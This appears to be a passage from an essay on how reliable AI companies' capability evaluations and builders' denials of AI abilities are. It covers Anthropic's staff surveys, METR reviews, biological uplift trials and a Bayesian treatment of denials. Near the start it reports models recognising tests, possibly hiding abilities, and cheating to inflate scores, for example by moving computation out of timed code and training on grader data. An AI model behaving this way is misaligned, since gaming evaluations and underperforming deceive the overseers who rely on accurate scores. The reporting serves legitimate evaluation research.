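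A model may also refuse a dangerous task, or behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic deals with refusals by also testing versions of the model that have had no training to avoid harm. Test recognition is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

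Pushing a model harder can produce the opposite error, an inflated score. When Anthropic's testing software repeatedly encouraged Opus 4.5 to keep improving a program, the model often broke the task's rules and got a score it did not deserve. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found subtler ways to cheat. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, it moved a calculation to a part of the program that the test did not time. In another test, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the scores.

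Chance also affects whether a model fails. In May 2025 Anthropic gave its models 30 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted a success if any attempt worked. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 5% of them has about a 21% chance of failing all 30. Someone who made 100 attempts with that model would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The right margin depends on who can improve the model after its release. A better scaffold alone can greatly raise a model's accuracy, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7. A company that keeps control of its model can test it again when scaffolds improve, but it can't recall the model's weights (its parameters) once it has published them. The margin for a model with published weights therefore has to cover anything that anyone might ever build around it.

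### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

As the short tasks became too easy for models, Anthropic increasingly relied on asking its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The questions changed somewhat between surveys.

| Model | Staff asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 | None thought it could |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 | None thought it could |
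| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Five did not at first choose "unlikely" within three months; after follow-up questions, four of them did and one never answered directly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One thought it already could; four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on its scaffold |

In the first survey, each person spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own research. Anthropic decided that the survey would rule out the ability if fewer than half of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of how much it increased their productivity was below threefold. This standard is lenient because three of ten experts could say the model had the ability without changing the result. The survey of Opus 4.5 would also have met it. The median participant reported a 100% improvement, or twofold productivity, although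 the mean improvement was 220%, or more than threefold.

For Opus 4.6, the survey was the main evidence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which would cover estimates of both 0.1% and 45%, though only the first would be reassuring. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

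Anthropic also sent follow-up questions only to the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The five may well have misread the question, but some of the other 11 may have too, and Anthropic didn't ask them. Questioning only the higher-risk answers can make the model look less capable, but not more. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

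Anthropic wrote in its summary that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. This was inaccurate because one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. That error exaggerates what AI can do, whereas the wording of Anthropic's survey probably encouraged people to understate it. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

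Anthropic used the survey again for Mythos Preview. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that one of the 18 participants thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher. The proportion who gave the new model a serious chance was no higher than it had initially been for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview did much better on Anthropic's research tasks. In one task, it made a program 399 times as fast, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6. Because the surveys have so few participants and their questions change, they can detect little short of a model that nearly everyone thinks could do the job.

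Anthropic has also used a simpler argument. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and that the risk from it therefore remained low given the existing safeguards. This is sensible if the earlier finding about Mythos Preview was right, but any mistake in that finding carries over to Opus 4.8.

### OpenAI's count of completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much of the company's research its agents could do by estimating how often they completed tasks that its researchers gave them. It did not ask anyone to predict whether a model could replace a person. By October, the agents were completing tasks of two to four hours an estimated half the time, or slightly less.

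This measure has two advantages over Anthropic's survey. It shows gradual change, while the answer to a survey question about replacing a researcher may be "no" for a year and then suddenly "yes". The researchers also want the agents to succeed, so they have a strong reason to get the most out of them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

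But the researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they learn what agents are good at and assign only those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the agents do not improve. It may also fall while the agents get better, if the researchers assign more ambitious tasks. OpenAI also did not say what success rate would be dangerous, so its figures are not a finding that a model is below a threshold.

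They do support a narrower denial, that agents cannot yet replace OpenAI's researchers, because the agents still failed at most tasks that involved writing model-serving code. The evidence was similar in September, when OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

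### Biological weapons

A model could pass every written biology exam and still be of little use to an attacker, so the best evidence comes from *uplift trials*, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, had reported such a trial for biological weapons.

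Anthropic later ran a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a plan for a difficult virology task. It decided in advance that the result would be an important warning sign if people using Claude scored at least twice as high on average as people with only the internet, or if they made fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18. People using Opus 4.5 made 5.8 critical errors and scored 0.668, which was 1.97 times the internet-only average. A score of 0.678 would have been double. No trial of this kind could reliably detect so small a difference, so "about twofold" describes the result much better than "below the threshold".

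Anthropic called its thresholds highly conservative and did not treat twofold as the point where a model becomes dangerous. It reasoned that a single critical error would probably make a plan fail, and that people who write a good plan may still fail in the laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without language models. Only 5.2% of those with a model completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with a model did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have lowered the chance of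 success or greatly raised it.

The trial, which took place in the summer of 2025, is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about experts, who may need only a single piece of advice from a model, and none about later models. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had released at least two more generations of Claude.

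Anthropic now uses two biological and chemical thresholds, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In June 2026 it found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. It still applied protective measures for both, according to gentic.news. In November it found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

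The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November finding but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden large improvement in advance. His doubt is reasonable because nobody can ethically test whether a model can help create a new weapon, so companies test related skills and compare each model with the previous one. If a new model acquired a skill that no test covered, the comparison would miss it.

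Slow improvement can mislead testers too. In its report on Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small changes add up until a model crosses a threshold unnoticed. If each model is 10% better than the last, every comparison between successive models will look reassuring, but after eight models the ability will have more than doubled.

### Outside reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's findings, and each time it accepted the conclusion but criticised the evidence. In its review of the survey on Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) gave a similar reason in March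 when it accepted that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low.

Months of safe public use are good evidence, but they come too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. METR's checks also came late. METR sent Anthropic its finished review of the survey on 27 April 2026, almost three weeks after Anthropic announced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

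In its review, METR also questioned the threshold. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI progress could speed up dangerously even if people still chose the direction of the research and AI did only the engineering and experiments. A correct finding that a model lacks an ability can therefore be poor evidence of safety if the threshold is in the wrong place.

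In October METR reviewed Anthropic's August finding that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the finding was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They were less confident in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

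Mistakes about models' limits matter more if those limits are the main reason for thinking the models safe. Two weeks later, METR reported that one such limit might no longer hold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much better access this time. Its accompanying study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

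Readers cannot fully check this judgement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

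Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR shares a building with staff from AI companies, that some of its employees have close friends at those companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. These are serious conflicts of interest, and METR disclosed the first two. But METR has repeatedly published criticisms that embarrassed Anthropic, including reviews that Anthropic had the right to veto. The conflicts therefore give more reason to doubt METR when it agrees with Anthropic than when it criticizes the company.

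METR reported later in November that capabilities are also becoming harder for reviewers to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Showing that a model lacks an ability requires tasks that it fails, and METR is finding it harder to write tasks that are difficult enough and still have answers it can check.

### Have companies revised their findings?

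Anthropic does not seem to have publicly reversed any of these findings about the same model, in either direction. Between February and August 2026, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but the later rating covered newer models. In the August report, it also changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The new thresholds make findings harder to compare, since the same model could be above one threshold and below the other.

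The lack of reversals is only weak evidence that the findings were right. Anthropic usually replaces a model within months and then tests the new one, so it has little reason to recheck what it found about the old one. A proper check would be to retest old models with the best current prompts and scaffolds and count how many would now cross the thresholds that applied at their release.

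## How much should a builder's denial change a forecast?

A forecaster may expect AI to gain some ability by a certain date and then hear a builder deny that it will. How much the forecast should change depends on how much more likely the builder is to deny an ability that won't arrive by that date than one that will. People often confuse this with how often the builder has been wrong.

### Odds before and after a denial

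The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule for changing a forecast is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The *prior odds* are the forecaster's odds before hearing the builder's denial, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a denial if the ability is coming, divided by the chance of a denial if it is not. A ratio below 1 lowers the forecast, a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises it.

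Suppose that 80 out of 100 abilities arrive within the period, and that a builder denies 40% of those that will arrive and 80% of those that won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half, so a denial halves the odds from 4:1 to 2:1 and lowers the chance from 80% to about 67%. Counting the cases gives the same answer, because 32 of the 48 abilities the builder denies will arrive.

| | Arrive | Do not arrive | Total | Share that arrive |
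|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder denies | 32 | 16 | 48 | 67% |
| Builder does not deny | 48 | 4 | 52 | 92% |
| All abilities | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

A denial from this builder should lower a forecast, even though two thirds of its denials prove wrong, because the abilities it denies arrive less often than abilities in general. If the builder has not denied an ability, the chance that the ability arrives rises to 92%.

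A builder's denial should lower the forecast, even though such denials have a terrible record. A contract that pays a dollar if a given ability arrives would be worth 80 cents before the denial and 67 cents after it. Anyone who treats the denial as a sign that the ability will arrive, and pays more than 80 cents, would lose over 13 cents per contract on average. The ability is still likely to arrive, but only because most abilities do.

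A builder who denies everything is wrong 80% of the time, and those denials provide no information because their likelihood ratio is 1. The other builder's error rate is 67%, close enough that 48 denials would barely suffice to tell the two apart.

Error rates also depend on the field. If the first builder worked in a field where only 20% of abilities arrive, 8 of 72 denials (11%) would prove wrong, even though the builder's judgement was the same. This may partly explain why Rodney Brooks's forecasts about robots and cars have a better record than other people's doubts about language models.

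Treating a builder's denial as evidence that an ability is coming makes sense only if the builder denies abilities that are coming more often than abilities that aren't. That could happen, because people tend to deny an ability only after others have begun to predict it. But a forecaster who knows that people are discussing an ability should already have raised its prior probability, and the denial may well then count as evidence against it.

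### What distorts an estimate of the ratio

Even a carefully scored collection of denials isn't enough to calculate the ratio. It shows how many denials turned out to be wrong, but the ratio also depends on the abilities that the builder could have denied and didn't. Limitations sections in developers' papers have this gap, while surveys and tournaments avoid it by asking everyone the same questions.

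Memory makes forecasts worse because people recall famous errors most easily. Suppose they remember all 32 of the first builder's failed denials but only 4 of the 16 that held. They will think the builder's denials fail 89% of the time. Since that is higher than the 80% of abilities that arrive overall, they will calculate a likelihood ratio of 2, when the true figure is one half. They will then treat a denial as evidence that the ability will arrive, when it is evidence that it won't.

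A repeated claim adds evidence only if the speaker has learned something new since last making it and could have changed their position. A well-known builder may make the same claim in a dozen interviews. Someone who treats each interview as new evidence with a ratio of one half will halve the odds twelve times, which takes a chance of 80% down to 0.1%. It is also a mistake to count the claim as twelve errors if it turns out to be false. Similarly, several builders who all rely on one argument, such as the argument from next-word prediction, provide little more evidence than one of them.

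Denials without dates distort a track record too, because events can refute them but hardly ever confirm them. They are also hard to use in a forecast, because the forecaster has to guess what "never" implies about the next five years, and the speaker might not have had that period in mind.

Even dated denials give a misleading record if they are scored too early, because a denial can fail at any time but can't be counted as correct until its deadline. Suppose the builder's 48 denials all run for ten years and the 32 failures arrive at a steady rate. After five years, 16 denials have failed and none has reached its deadline, so the builder seems to have been wrong every time. A better method is to divide the number of failures by the total number of years the denials have been open to failure. The 32 surviving denials have lasted five years each and the 16 failed ones lasted two and a half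 years on average, which makes 200 years in total and a failure rate of 8% a year.

### The case for extra weight

Someone who thinks a builder's denial should count for more than an outsider's could argue as follows:

1. Builders know things that outsiders don't, such as what is in the training data, which training runs failed and what unreleased models can do.
2. This knowledge helps them predict what later systems will do.
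3. Builders profit when people think their systems are capable, so they deny an ability only when they really believe it is missing.
4. So builders seldom deny an ability that is coming, and the likelihood ratio for their denials is low.

The first premise is true only of people close to the system, which often excludes executives and spokespeople.

The second premise is the weakest. A failed training run shows that one method did not work at one scale. Rémi Coulom, for example, could not have known that DeepMind would supply what his Go program lacked. Inside knowledge is therefore a good reason to trust a builder's claim about the current model or a successor already in training, but a poor reason to trust one about the next ten years.

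The third premise doesn't account for denials that benefit the speaker, such as those that protect a company from blame. Even when a denial goes against the speaker's interests, that makes a lie less likely but doesn't prevent an honest mistake. Most of the denials that proved wrong in the history of AI seem to have been honest.

### The case for a discount

The opposite argument is that a builder's denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so forecasters should mostly ignore it. Its supporters cite the habits that lead builders to underrate systems, such as inferring too much from how they trained a model. They also argue that a pessimistic builder will deny many abilities that are coming, and that progress is now fast enough to make a denial outdated within months.

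Builders have these habits, but so do many other people, and builders have also promised far too much. The habits are a reason to discount a builder's denial more than an outsider's only if builders have them more strongly.

Pessimism does not necessarily make denials uninformative either, because a pessimist also denies more of the abilities that are not coming. If the builder in the example denied 50% of the abilities that are coming and 90% of the others, the ratio would rise only from 0.5 to 0.56, and the forecast after a denial would rise from 67% to 69%. The ratio would come close to 1 only if the builder denied nearly everything. With rates of 80% and 95%, for example, it is 0.84.

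A forecaster who starts at 80% has already allowed for fast progress, so discounting the denial because progress is fast counts the same fact twice. The exception is a speaker who has not noticed the progress. Someone who last tried these systems a year ago would probably make the same denial whether or not the ability was now close, so the likelihood ratio for that denial is near 1.

### A procedure

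Both arguments turn on details of the claim and the speaker, so a forecaster should look at those before choosing a ratio:

1. Split the statement into claims about mechanism, present ability and future limits, and judge each separately.
2. Describe a test that would settle each claim, and a date for it. If no test could, leave the forecast alone.
3. Find out how recently the speaker used the best system available.
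4. Ask what the speaker gains if people believe the claim, and whether they said the same when it was inconvenient.
5. Compare the claim with the trend in measured performance. The trend belongs in the prior, so a denial that rests on the same measurements should not move the forecast a second time.

### Yann LeCun on chores and driving

A denial that LeCun made in Seoul on 12 October 2026 is still open. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old can do without any training. He added that there were no "level five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could, although any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. He concluded there was a huge gap between understanding language and understanding the real world.

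Yann LeCun's remarks about robots and cars are claims about present ability, and both were true. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, also reports his claim about mechanism, that language models lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. His claim about future limits is that bigger language models will not close the gap. He does not deny that robots will do chores one day, and his company, AMI Labs, is developing technology for them. So there are two things to forecast, when a robot will match a ten-year-old and whether a language model will direct it, and LeCun is sceptical only about the second.

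LeCun has also narrowed an older claim. iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) quotes him as saying that current AI merely replays human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. He made neither exception when he discussed new problems in March 2025. Anyone scoring his record should treat the two versions as separate claims, because otherwise they will overlook the older one's failure.

The closest existing test of this claim is probably the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which software controls a simulated two-armed robot through 100 household tasks. But its organisers supply 200 human demonstrations of each task, so entrants can train on the chores being tested. To settle the claim, a better test would put a real robot in 20 homes its makers had never seen, ask it to do ten chores without remote help, and compare it with ten-year-olds. "Without any training" would have to mean without training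 on those chores, since a ten-year-old has had ten years of practice at handling things.

For driving, one could give a general-purpose system 50 hours of practice and then an ordinary driving test. The number of hours matters, since LeCun said in 2025 that people need a few dozen, and most teenagers would fail with only "a few".

LeCun's company works on this problem, so he probably follows it closely, but he may not have known what the newest systems could do. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only the month before, and entries for the challenge did not close until four days after he spoke. Older results supported him. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the best systems fully completed only 16% of long household tasks. But it tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, and by October GPT-5 was more than a year old.

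LeCun raised $1 billion for AMI Labs, according to Dina, and the company gains if manufacturers think language models are unsuited to robots. Two days after his remarks, an AMI researcher was also in Seoul, recommending world models for factories. But LeCun already held this view of language models when he was at Meta.

김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that the researcher wanted to combine a world model with a *vision-language-action model*, which is usually a language model adapted to take in camera images and produce movements. This could make the dispute hard to settle, because both sides can claim the success if a robot built this way works.

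Scores in the challenge rose from 2025 to 2026. The challenge ranks entries by Q-score, the average share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. The 2025 winner scored 0.260 on 50 tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026, which scored 0.615 on 100 tasks despite a shorter time limit. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports 0.641 on the public version of the tasks.

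The runner-up fully completed 41% of its attempts. If the outcome of each chore is independent of the others, a robot with that success rate would finish three in a row about 7% of the time, less often than a parent would expect of a ten-year-old.

In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) let the language model GPT-6 Astra practise chores in the simulator. It tried one difficult part at a time, compared its failures with human demonstrations and wrote notes for later copies of itself, with no change to its parameters. It then scored 0.639 on 14 tasks, while the robot model the team had trained on all the demonstrations scored 0.108.

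They had picked tasks their own model did badly on, so the comparison favors Astra. But He and colleagues cite another test in which a system built on Astra completed 37% of all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Astra also had help from ordinary software that turned its instructions into joint movements, and the simulation paused while Astra thought. An attempt typically took 17 times as long as the simulated events and cost tens of dollars. Astra was poor at pouring and sometimes at placing things precisely.

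Larchenko and colleagues also sorted their robot models' failures on ten tasks by type. Between 2025 and 2026, failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half, while failures of dexterity did not fall. This fits poorly with LeCun's explanation, since the remaining problem seems to be more the robot's dexterity than its understanding of the task. He could fairly reply that dexterity depends on predicting how objects will behave.

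*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) also provides some evidence about learning in hours, though not about driving. AI agents had 128 practice episodes on each of six hard chores, plus pictures of someone completing the chore. That is about 14 hours per chore if an episode lasts as long as the average human demonstration. The agents scored 46.5% on average, with scores from 9% on one chore to 100% on another.

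All these scores come from simulators. On 12 tabletop tasks with real robots, the Shanghai laboratory's model succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 27% for an older model. Unfamiliar surroundings remain a problem. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, one robot model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when conditions differed from those in its training.

There is even less evidence from homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that served breakfast in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment. The manufacturer has put 100 of these robots into household testing. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) reports a waiting list for robot cleaning at €26 an hour, which is evidence of demand more than of ability. Analysts quoted in *General-purpose home robots face sensing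 test* (Liao, 2026) say the market is at an early stage.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a robot will pass the ten-chore test by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance that, if one does, a language model will direct it. LeCun's remarks should not change the first figure, because he expects such robots eventually and everyone already knew that they did not exist.

The second figure depends on how likely LeCun was to say this if language models will succeed. He has kept his view through o3, the proofs of 2026 and a fifty-fold change in his calculation about children and text, so 95% seems a fair guess, compared with 99% if they will fail. The ratio of these figures is 0.96, which lowers the forecast from 60% to 59%. His arguments may deserve more weight, but the forecaster has to judge them on their merits. An admission from LeCun that language models would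 succeed would be far more informative. On the same guesses, he is five times as likely to make it if they will succeed than if they will fail, so it would raise the forecast from 60% to 88%.
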